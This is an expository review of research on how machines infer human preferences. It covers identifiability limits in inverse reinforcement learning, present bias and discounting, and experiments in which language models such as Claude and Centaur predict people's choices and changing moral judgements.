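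All three pairs make the same prediction about tonight, but the last one implies that a helpful machine should turn the television off. Charging a dollar would distinguish the first two pairs, because someone with a β of 4 would nearly always refuse to pay. No experiment on her choices could distinguish the first pair from the last, because every value in the last pair has changed sign. Losing a dollar then counts as a gain, so the predictions still match.

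Most designers would reject the negative pair at once, on the sensible assumption that people don't consistently pursue what they least want. But that assumption comes from the designers' beliefs about people, and nothing in her viewing record supports it.

The difference between the first two pairs is less serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a machine using the Boltzmann rule can assume the wrong positive value of β and still rank a person's options correctly, provided the rest of its model is right. A wrong β multiplies all the values it infers by the same factor. The first two pairs disagree about the dollar charge only because the example fixes the value of a dollar in advance. If the machine also learned that value from her choices, it would be multiplied by the same factor, and the advice would not change.

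### How much of the ease is ease of prediction

A machine needs only the viewer's policy to predict what she will do tonight, and the figure of 88% is enough. To infer what she wants, even tonight, it also needs a model of how she turns wants into actions. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. When engineers want a machine to imitate someone, the inferred reward function doesn't have to match her real motives, but the match matters a great deal when they want to know what those motives are.

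This is also true of present wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A machine that had learned only to predict Ben's choices might hand him the anchovies. To discover that he wants tuna, it would need to know something about his beliefs, for example that he must have misread the label, since he hates anchovies.

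"Present want" can therefore mean what someone is about to choose or what she is trying to get. In the first sense, learning present wants is the same as predicting choices, but Christiano's complete table would also predict what she will choose tomorrow and what she would say about her own good. With realistic data, present wants in this sense are easier to learn because records of present choices are more plentiful, but unlimited data would remove that advantage. In the second sense, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to present wants as much as to any other kind.

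Some methods make present wants look easy to infer by assuming that people don't make mistakes. A recommendation system that assumes a user wants whatever she clicks on uses the second degenerate pair in the table above. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, notice a related assumption in many methods based on maximum entropy, a popular approach that treats choices as noisy. These methods implicitly treat the person as myopic, acting only on immediate reward. The machine can then read her rewards almost directly from how often she makes each choice. But if she chose salad because she wants to be healthy next year, the machine will wrongly conclude that she loves salad.

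Even prediction gets harder when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues point out that a pattern in past choices may not hold when the environment changes, and that predicting the new choices may require knowing the actual rewards. A service that only has data on the viewer with autoplay on may predict poorly what she would do without it.

Some present wants still seem easier to learn in the stronger sense. When the viewer searches for a film whose title she has forgotten, she has few ways to act against her own aim, and she will soon notice if she does. Christiano thinks a simple model of error works in narrow domains like this one. Her choice between an episode and sleep is just as immediate, but people could reasonably disagree about whether she is making a mistake. Where people might be acting against their own aims, then, present wants are easy to learn mostly in the sense that they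 are easy to predict, and the theorems don't establish how common such cases are.

### Preferences that reverse with time

A choice about money shows the same difficulty more clearly. Suppose someone has a *present bias*, giving extra weight to anything she can have immediately. She multiplies the value of every delayed payment by 0.8, however long the delay. She takes $100 now over $110 in a week, because the delayed $110 is worth only $88 to her. But she chooses $110 in five weeks over $100 in four, because both payments are delayed and she values them at $88 and $80. If she can choose again four weeks later, she will want the $100 instead.

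Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes *exponential* discounting, in which each week of delay multiplies value by the same factor γ. No value of γ fits both of her choices. Taking $100 now requires γ to be less than 100/110, or about 0.91, while waiting for the $110 requires it to be more. A machine with this model must treat at least one choice as a mistake, but it can't tell from the model which one.

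Another machine could put her present bias in the reward function instead of the planner. It would infer that she really values having money today and that neither choice was a mistake. Both interpretations fit her behaviour, but one implies that a helpful bank should lock away her $110, and the other that it should let her have the $100.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study this kind of person mathematically. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences never reverse merely because time has passed. They illustrate a reversal with a gym membership that costs 1, a workout that costs 16 and a later benefit worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with *k* set to 1 per step. Before joining, she values the whole plan at

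$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

so joining and exercising looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, the workout is immediate, and exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1. She now prefers to go home.

What she does depends on how she plans. Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated planner never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who sticks to her first plan, so she joins and exercises. All three have the same rewards.

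Skalse and Abate prove that a machine generally can't remove the effect of a person's impatience and work out what she would do if she discounted exponentially. This holds even if the machine has unlimited data about her behaviour and knows exactly what kind of planner she is and how she discounts. In nearly every environment with a definite end, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but a different best plan under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential factor matches the way she discounts the first step.

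This result gives present wants an advantage in one respect. A record of someone's behaviour shows what she chooses with the impatience she has, but it may not show what she would choose if she were less impatient. The viewer's opinion over lunch about how she ought to spend her evenings may be much closer to that less impatient choice.

### When a machine can recover the reward

Cao and colleagues work out what a machine can learn if it is told how rational a person is, how she discounts future rewards and how her environment works. They assume she chooses according to a version of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose there are 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each. Her reward function contains 30 numbers, but her policy contains only 20 independent ones, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The machine is therefore missing 10 numbers, one for each situation.

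The missing numbers are the values of being in each situation, including everything that might follow from it. For any set of such values *v*, there is exactly one reward function that explains the policy:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, λ how random her choices are, and *T* the probability that an action leads to the next situation *s′*. Her behaviour determines the first term but is consistent with any *v*. If she often goes to a café, she may enjoy the coffee or hope to meet someone there, and the machine can't learn which by observing more visits. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same limit. It chooses one representative from the possible reward functions and proves how accurately a machine can estimate it from limited data.

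More varied evidence can supply the missing numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that the machine can recover people's rewards up to a constant if it observes two people with the same rewards but different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choice. Sometimes observing a person with a deadline is enough, because the way her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can reveal the remaining rewards. This requires that the rewards stay the same from day to day, that the machine knows what the final outcome is worth, that the person can reach every situation, and that her actions have sufficiently varied effects.

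A streaming service could try this by having the viewer order some episodes a day in advance. But the proof requires her rewards to be the same in both conditions, and the machine to know from the start how rational she is and how she discounts future rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume the machine has that knowledge. Without it, observing her in new environments can't rule out the reversed planner and reward function, because that pair predicts her behaviour correctly in every environment.

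### The effect of small errors in the model

A machine is unlikely to know someone's discount rate exactly, and published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in an exponential discount rate can badly distort the inferred rewards.

Suppose two people can either go straight home or stop somewhere on the way. They have the same rewards, except that the second person gets an extra 90 for stopping and loses an extra 100 on the next step. Both discount each step by a factor of 0.9, so the later loss counts as 90 and cancels the gain, and they behave identically. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.8 counts the loss as only 80, which leaves a difference of 10 between them in the value of stopping. Because their behaviour is the same, the machine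 must infer the same rewards for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. If it assumes 0.89 instead, the difference shrinks to 1, but multiplying the extra gain and loss by 100 raises it to 100.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two picked at random. Skalse and Abate prove that if the machine assumes a discount rate that is even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same weakness in a wide class of models.

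An error about how the environment works can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, on which someone who tries to move right may slide diagonally. Two reward functions can both favour moving right on this floor but favour opposite directions on firm ground. The same problem arises if the floor is firm but the person thinks it is slippery, because the machine interprets her actions as if she knew it was firm.

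Small errors in measuring behaviour also matter. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee makes almost the same choices as someone who slightly prefers coffee to tea, even though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such weak preferences wouldn't be very worrying on their own, but they prove that requiring the rewards to be of a certain overall size doesn't remove the problem.

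These are worst-case results that allow for every possible reward function. Real people probably don't have enormous hidden rewards that cancel at exactly their own discount rate. Skalse and Abate suggest that machines might do better if designers restricted the reward functions they consider, for example to simple ones, or combined behaviour with other kinds of data. But a restricted set must still include the true reward function, so to get a guarantee, designers have to assume something about what people want as well as how they plan.

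### Adding assumptions about people

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about them. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they are about what counts as reasonable behaviour or which wants are likely. They hope a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

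Assuming that β is positive would rule out the reversed explanation of the viewer's habit. A designer could also assume that regretting a choice the next morning is evidence that it was a mistake, which would make the viewer's 7 am opinion useful. Evans and colleagues' models of hyperbolic discounting go further and specify which mistakes to expect. Other researchers have tried to get machines to learn people's biases from data, but these experiments also need initial assumptions.

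Examining how someone reaches a decision might also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, but her action is the same. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could tell these cases apart by checking whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But the engineer would need to know what the program's variables represent, and nobody has labelled the equivalent parts of a human brain.

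Some of these assumptions are safer for certain wants than for others. It is safe to assume that someone looking for her keys is acting in ways roughly suited to finding them, but much riskier to assume that her pension contributions are roughly suited to the retirement she wants. To that extent, the claim that present wants are easier to infer is consistent with the theorems, but it depends on people making fewer mistakes when they act on those wants.

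### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, thinks researchers have overestimated how hard it is to learn wants that people haven't yet shown. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he has never met the man or seen him near a scorpion. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as his health. Statistical methods can also predict unseen preferences, as Spotify does with music, but they work badly for highly personal situations and for events that have never happened before.

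The inference works because people value many things as a means to something else. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. If a machine knows that she wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccines work, it can predict that she will want the vaccine. If it sees her getting vaccinated, it can work backwards to her wish to avoid flu. de Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is its value for its own sake, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person values:

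$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Suppose having flu is worth −50 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes the vaccine would reduce her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss is 7.5 without the vaccine and 2.5 with it, so the vaccine is worth 5 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

An ordinary utility function would record how much Miriam values the vaccine but not why. A machine using it might infer that she enjoys injections, and it would have no reason to offer her other ways of avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx therefore wants machines to represent the connections between a person's values, for example as a network of causes and effects.

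If he is right, present wants aren't always the easiest to learn first. The cousin's wish about tonight follows from a lasting concern for his own health, and nearly everyone has a similar concern for theirs. A machine could learn that concern first and use it to predict both present and future wants, including wants about disasters that nobody has experienced.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to his argument. If every value in his formula changes sign, the formula still holds. For example, someone who wanted flu would want to avoid the vaccine. A machine can use the connections between values to infer new ones from those it knows, but it must first have some reason to think that Miriam dislikes being ill. The argument also assumes that people's values fit together rationally. From the viewer's opinion that sleep is good for her, a machine could infer that she values an automatic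 switch-off at 11 pm, but it would be wrong about what she chooses when the episode ends.

de Font-Reaulx raises a related problem himself. Suppose a man values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A machine that understood how his values and beliefs fit together could work out both that he wants a cigarette now and that he wouldn't want one if he knew the facts. de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should help him smoke.

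## Experiments in which machines predict people's choices and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show what a person wants, but a machine may still predict the behaviour. Most experiments on such prediction ask people to choose between gambles or play simple games, and test whether a machine can predict their next choice. These experiments therefore study present wants in the weaker sense of what someone is about to choose.

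### Past choices or written instructions

People who want an AI agent to act for them can show it their past choices or describe what they like. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two methods. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026, and 296 finished the experiment. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 who seemed to have pasted in their instructions and six whose instructions were useless (one wrote only "select A"), which left 267.

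Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote a prompt, or instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar lotteries, and could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote. Finally they chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries, most of them slightly altered versions of the first set. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that these new choices would be the standard for judging the agent's choices, since subjects might otherwise have tried to match their own instructions. Subjects had a reason to write useful prompts because a bonus depended on one randomly drawn lottery, which either they or an agent had chosen.

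Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the prompt to another. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the subject's new choices, and the copy with the prompt predicted 71%.

| Predictor | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the subject | 65% |
| Claude with two easy choices | 68% |
| Claude with the subject's own prompt | 71% |
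| Claude with a prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude with all 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Out of 13 new questions, Claude got about 8.5 right with no personal information, 9.2 with the prompt and 9.6 with the subject's own choices. Most of the improvement over random guessing came from what Claude could predict about anybody, and the subject's choices added nine percentage points.

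Two past choices were enough to match the prompt, as long as they weren't easy. In an easy choice, one lottery is plainly better or pays much more on average, so nearly everyone picks it and we learn little about the person from the answer.

The subjects seem to have had difficulty writing the prompts. When Claude wrote a prompt from the same 13 choices, following the same directions as the subject, its prompt worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239. Subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, and found similar results, except that GPT-5.4's prompts were no better than the subjects' own, though it reached 74% when it read Claude's prompts.

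Some people were harder to predict than others. Six of the first 13 questions looked for patterns of choice named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which shouldn't change the preference under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For each such pattern a subject showed, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for predictions from the prompt and 2.6 points lower for predictions from the choices. The two kinds of prediction were about equally accurate for subjects who showed none. Ellis and Huang think people with these patterns may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still show in their choices.

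Subjects also decided whether another agent should use their choices or their prompts to act on their behalf. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%. Excluding ties, 56% of subjects picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often inaccurate.

### How much a gap of three points means

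The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, about two-fifths of a question per person. It is also a gap between two sources of evidence about the same target. The prompts described how subjects wanted to choose between lotteries, and nobody asked them which gambles would be good for them. The result is therefore relevant to how a person should communicate a present want, but it doesn't show that present wants are easier to learn than beliefs about one's own good.

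The scoring also treats a subject's choices as correct when they conflict with her written instructions. Suppose she writes "always take the higher average payment" and then, in the new questions, twice chooses a safe lottery with a lower average payment. An agent that followed her instruction would lose two marks. She might say afterwards that the agent was right and she had lost her nerve, or that her instruction had been too simple, but the experiment doesn't show which is true.

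It is also unclear how much room for improvement there is. People don't always answer the same question in the same way twice, and the new questions weren't exact repeats, so we don't know how well subjects would have predicted themselves. The economic formula offers a rough comparison. It gives a prize of *x* dollars the value

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

where ρ measures dislike of risk, and it adds random errors in the same way as the Boltzmann rule. With ρ at 0.5, an even chance of $40 is worth the same as a certain $10. This simple formula did as well as Claude, and so did a version of prospect theory, a psychological account that allows for Allais's patterns. Claude therefore extracted about as much from 13 choices as economists' usual tools can.

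In about a quarter of cases, the agent given a person's choices and the agent given her written prompt made different predictions. When Ellis and Huang gave a new agent both kinds of information, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang link the difference to how the two companies train their models. If so, whether a person's agent acts on what she wrote or on what she did may depend on which company's model she uses.

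### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues went beyond lotteries and tried to predict behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. In one, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and in another they say whether a letter matches the one they saw two letters ago. Binz and colleagues called this collection Psych-101 and used it to adapt Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of additional parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size, to predict what people chose. They named the result Centaur.

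The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^−0.44, or about 64%. The table converts the other scores in the same way. The cognitive models are earlier ones that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

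| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The percentages can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the tasks offer different numbers of answers. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

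The test tasks differed in how new they were. The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. Psych-101 included slot-machine experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning was a bigger step, since Binz and colleagues had deliberately left it out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there too. The researchers also report good results on six other kinds of experiment missing from the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

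According to the methods section of *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, each text contains everything a participant did in one session, so when Centaur predicts a new person's fiftieth choice, it has the first forty-nine to go on. Psych-101 has little information about individual differences such as age or personality, and its participants come mostly from rich Western countries. Centaur is therefore good evidence that a machine can continue a record of someone's behaviour, but not that it can use a description of a stranger to predict what she will want.

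### Whether Centaur captures how people think

Binz and colleagues hope Centaur will help psychologists work towards a unified theory of the mind. Their critics mostly accept that it predicts well but doubt that its predictions reveal much about how people think.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), a critique from two research institutes in Hangzhou, tests whether Centaur follows an experiment's instructions. The test used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of what the participant did. Another removed everything except the participant's choices. A third replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, so a system that followed the order would have predicted real people's choices very badly.

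Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or misleading ones, and on two of the four when it had only the bare choices. It did worse than with the original text, so the context made some difference. According to the critique, Centaur relies heavily on statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat the last answer or switch.

Such cues are legitimate for predicting present choices. If a woman tends to switch slot machines after every loss, a program that has learned this about her will often predict her choices correctly. But the habit doesn't show whether she switches because she thinks the machines run in streaks, is bored, or wants to compare them. Those explanations lead to different predictions once the game changes, and to different advice about how to play it.

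*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more broadly that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human minds and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter changes a task in simple ways or gives absurd instructions. It adds that even if Centaur passed such tests, scientists might learn nothing about why people behave as they do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise objects to treating matching behaviour as a sign of matching mechanisms, and calls for closer examination of the contents of the training data.

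Binz and colleagues give one example of prediction leading to an explanation. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, approved of them. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, generated the hypothesis that people count the approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In those cases, people had picked the product approved by fewer but more reliable experts. A formula that blended counting approvals with following the most reliable expert then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person can understand it.

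So a good predictor can help researchers build a model of rational behaviour, at least for a small, well-defined choice. Someone still had to examine the leftover cases and think of the blended rule. The formula also does not show whether combining experts' ratings in this way is a mistake.

### Earlier attempts to model people's errors

Other researchers have tried to model errors directly. Evans and colleagues, whose 2016 model of temptation appeared earlier in the example of the television viewer, wanted a machine to infer what people value even when their plans fail or their beliefs are false. Their method starts with many possible descriptions of a person, each combining her values with her beliefs and biases. For each description, the machine works out how likely that person would be to act as she did, and then applies Bayes' rule:

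$$P(\text{description}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{description})\,P(\text{description})$$

In one example, a man walks to lunch through a small grid of streets. He passes close to a doughnut shop, continues towards a vegetarian café, and ends up buying doughnuts at a second branch next to the café. If he had just wanted doughnuts, he would have stopped at the first branch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man who prefers doughnuts takes this route 2% of the time, and a man who prefers the café but gives in to nearby temptation takes it 40% of the time. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the second now has a probability of 0.40/0.42, or about 95%. The machine therefore infers that he values the café more, although he bought doughnuts.

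The model handles false beliefs in the same way. Someone who walks to a noodle shop, finds it shut and eats at the café next door probably wanted noodles and didn't know the shop would be shut. Evans and colleagues also showed such walks to people, who explained them by temptation and mistaken belief, much as the model did.

The machine can only consider errors its designers have listed. Rohin Shah and colleagues' *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examined whether it could learn the errors from data instead. The experiments used simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, who moved around small grids. A neural network learned how each simulated person planned, and the machine then used the network to work out the person's rewards.

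Behaviour alone can't separate how a person plans from what they find rewarding, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. In one version, the machine was given the true rewards for some tasks, learned the bias from those, and applied it to the others. In the other, the researchers assumed that people plan nearly optimally, and the machine learned only the departures from that. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a less exact planner than a conventional program, and this lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Both assumptions are also easier to satisfy in a simulation, because a researcher can look up a simulated person's rewards, whereas a real person's rewards are what the method was supposed to find.

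### Language models' predictions of human error

Language models were a possible shortcut, because they learn from text full of people making mistakes and describing them. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on nearly 10,000 gambling problems, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

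Liu and colleagues measured how well the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with a simple rule that always takes the higher average payment. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with the choices themselves. Larger models overstated how closely people follow the rule even more than smaller ones, with Llama's correlation with the rule rising from 0.57 for a small version to 0.80 for a large one. GPT-4o's answers were closer to what humans had chosen when it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people.

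The rule is a strict standard of rationality. A person who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 60% chance of $10 gives up a dollar on average, but she may dislike risk. Some of what Liu and colleagues measured may therefore be the models' failure to account for ordinary caution, which is not an error.

A second experiment tested the reverse task of inferring preferences from choices. The model was given a story in which a person chooses some sweets over others, and it judged how strongly the choice shows that she likes one kind. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges, who also tend to treat other people as rational. If a machine infers too much from a single choice, a human reviewer is therefore likely to make the same inference and miss the error.

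Those models are now old, and the results of tests from 2025 and 2026 are more complicated. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how training on human ratings affects a model's predictions of people's decisions. The study compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version trained further to give answers people approve of. Both predicted 10,050 real decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale and may be lying.

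The base model predicted people better than the version trained for human approval in 213 of 235 comparisons. Base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the models were explicitly told to predict what a human would do. But the approval-trained versions did better on single-round games, by about four to one, and on lotteries, by about two to one. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history with each other.

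Shapira and colleagues conclude that training on ratings moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people endorse. This improves predictions when people behave roughly as a textbook recommends, but worsens them once people start to retaliate, bluff or return favours. The results are counts of wins, so a narrow win weighs as much as a wide one, and nobody in the study asked the players which behaviour they endorsed. Still, the findings cast some doubt on the idea that training on people's immediate ratings simply teaches a machine what they want now, because this training seems to make a machine worse at predicting the next move in a dispute over a price.

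Newer models that reason at length may be catching up in other respects. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models with people on what payoff to expect from 121 games. Reasoning models' judgements were closer to people's than other models' were, though gaps remained in some games. People in this study judged games, whereas those in Liu and colleagues' experiment made choices, and careful thought may help more with judgements. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but the most advanced ones often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. Bini and colleagues studied the models' own answers, however, so it is unclear whether a model that reasons correctly about probabilities would predict that a person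 won't.

### Scoring a prediction against the next choice

In most of these experiments, the machine's predictions are scored against another choice. Ellis and Huang's whole session took 27 minutes on average, and Centaur usually had to predict the next key a participant pressed. This design favours present wants, because whatever a machine learns about someone's later regrets or her opinion of her own habits improves its score only if it helps to predict what she does next.

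No lottery in Ellis and Huang's experiment made subjects wait longer for one prize than for another, so the experiment can't show how much impatience makes people's choices differ from their plans. Psych-101 includes experiments in which people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Centaur does well on these if it predicts that an impatient person will take the smaller reward, even if she wishes a month later that she had waited.

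Scoring predictions against a different record could change which target looks easier to predict. Suppose the television viewer plays another episode on eight nights out of ten, and says at lunch every day that she should have gone to bed. A program that always predicts another episode would be right about her choices 80% of the time, while one that always predicts she will favour sleep would be right about her lunchtime opinion every time. In this invented example, her belief about her own good is easier to predict than her choices, but an experiment that recorded only her choices could not show this.

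Ellis and Huang mention present bias as a subject for later work, along with people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. They add that people's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose. To compare the targets fairly, an experimenter would have to ask the same people at several times and in several ways, and report a separate score for each answer.

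## Repeated surveys of how wants change and how well people foresee it

Researchers can check a prediction about a gamble within minutes, but a machine that predicts what someone will want next year has to wait a year to find out whether it was right. By then she may have changed so much that what the machine learned about her no longer applies. It could ask her now what she expects to want, but people's forecasts of their own wants tend to be wrong in a particular direction. Several studies have measured these changes and errors by asking the same people the same questions more than once, or by comparing people's forecasts with what others report later.

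### The same kidney patients, several days apart

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imagined patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions.

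Sessions were about two days apart on average. Each contained 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. For each of these pairs, the researchers found each participant's usual answer and counted how often she departed from it. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

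People were more consistent about easy pairs. In one easy pair, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and the other patient's only advantage was that a transplant would add 15 years of life instead of 10. In the hardest pairs, four facts favoured each patient. People who considered more of the facts were less consistent, so inconsistency wasn't simply a sign of carelessness.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 new pairs. Two models of the same person tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

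Inconsistent people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared 153 participants who scored below the middle of the group on both kinds of stability with 147 who scored above it on both. Neural networks trained separately on each person were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model was less accurate than the personal ones for all kinds of participant. The paper reports these gaps as "5–16%", meaning percentage points.

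Some of this gap was inevitable, because a person who contradicts herself is hard to predict even if her views never change. The pattern of errors over time is better evidence of change. When the researchers trained a network on one session of an unstable participant's answers and tested it on later answers, its error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. Her views could have been drifting from what the network had learned, or she could have been getting tired and answering more randomly.

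The participants were members of the public judging what should happen to imaginary strangers, and for most the study lasted little more than a week. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about what people want for themselves, and little evidence about how those wants change over years.

### Real change and noise

Suppose two participants each compare patients A and B twice in each of three sessions. One answers AA, AA, BB and the other answers AB, AA, BA. The first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems to be wavering, but they get the same stability score because both chose patient A four times out of six. But if someone's two B answers fall at random among the six, both will land in the last session one time in fifteen. So among 404 people judging six pairs each, some apparent changes of mind will be accidents.

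If AA, AA, BB reflects a real change, the machine should now choose B, but if it reflects noise, the machine should use all six answers and choose A. Keswani and colleagues mention a training method that gives a person's latest choices more weight, and others designed to withstand noisy answers. With the wrong method, a machine will either treat passing lapses as new values or keep acting on values the person has given up.

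Even when a change is clearly not due to chance, its cause may be unclear. The most consistent participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking a short cut, which would make their early answers the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, and then their later answers would be better. Other participants kept using many facts, perhaps because their views were still forming or because they thought a decision about a kidney deserved that much care.

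Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle such questions, even when collected over many sessions, because choices don't show a person's reasons for changing. They recommend asking for reasons as well. They did ask people who finished all five sessions to describe their strategy, but only at the end, so the descriptions can't show when or why a strategy changed. The problem resembles the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that a person's behaviour alone can't separate her wants from her mistakes. Here, when her answers differ over time, a machine has to decide which of them, if either, was a mistake.

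### Retest agreement as a ceiling

Inconsistency also limits how accurate any prediction can appear. Suppose a man answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, two weeks apart, and each time has a 90% chance of giving his usual answer to each question. His two sets of answers will match on about 82 questions:

$$100\times(0.9^2+0.1^2)=82$$

This is his *retest agreement*. Because the man himself could reproduce only 82 of his answers, researchers often compare a machine's score with that number instead of with a perfect score. If the machine gets 74 answers right, they divide 74 by 82 and say that it reached about 90% of the possible accuracy.

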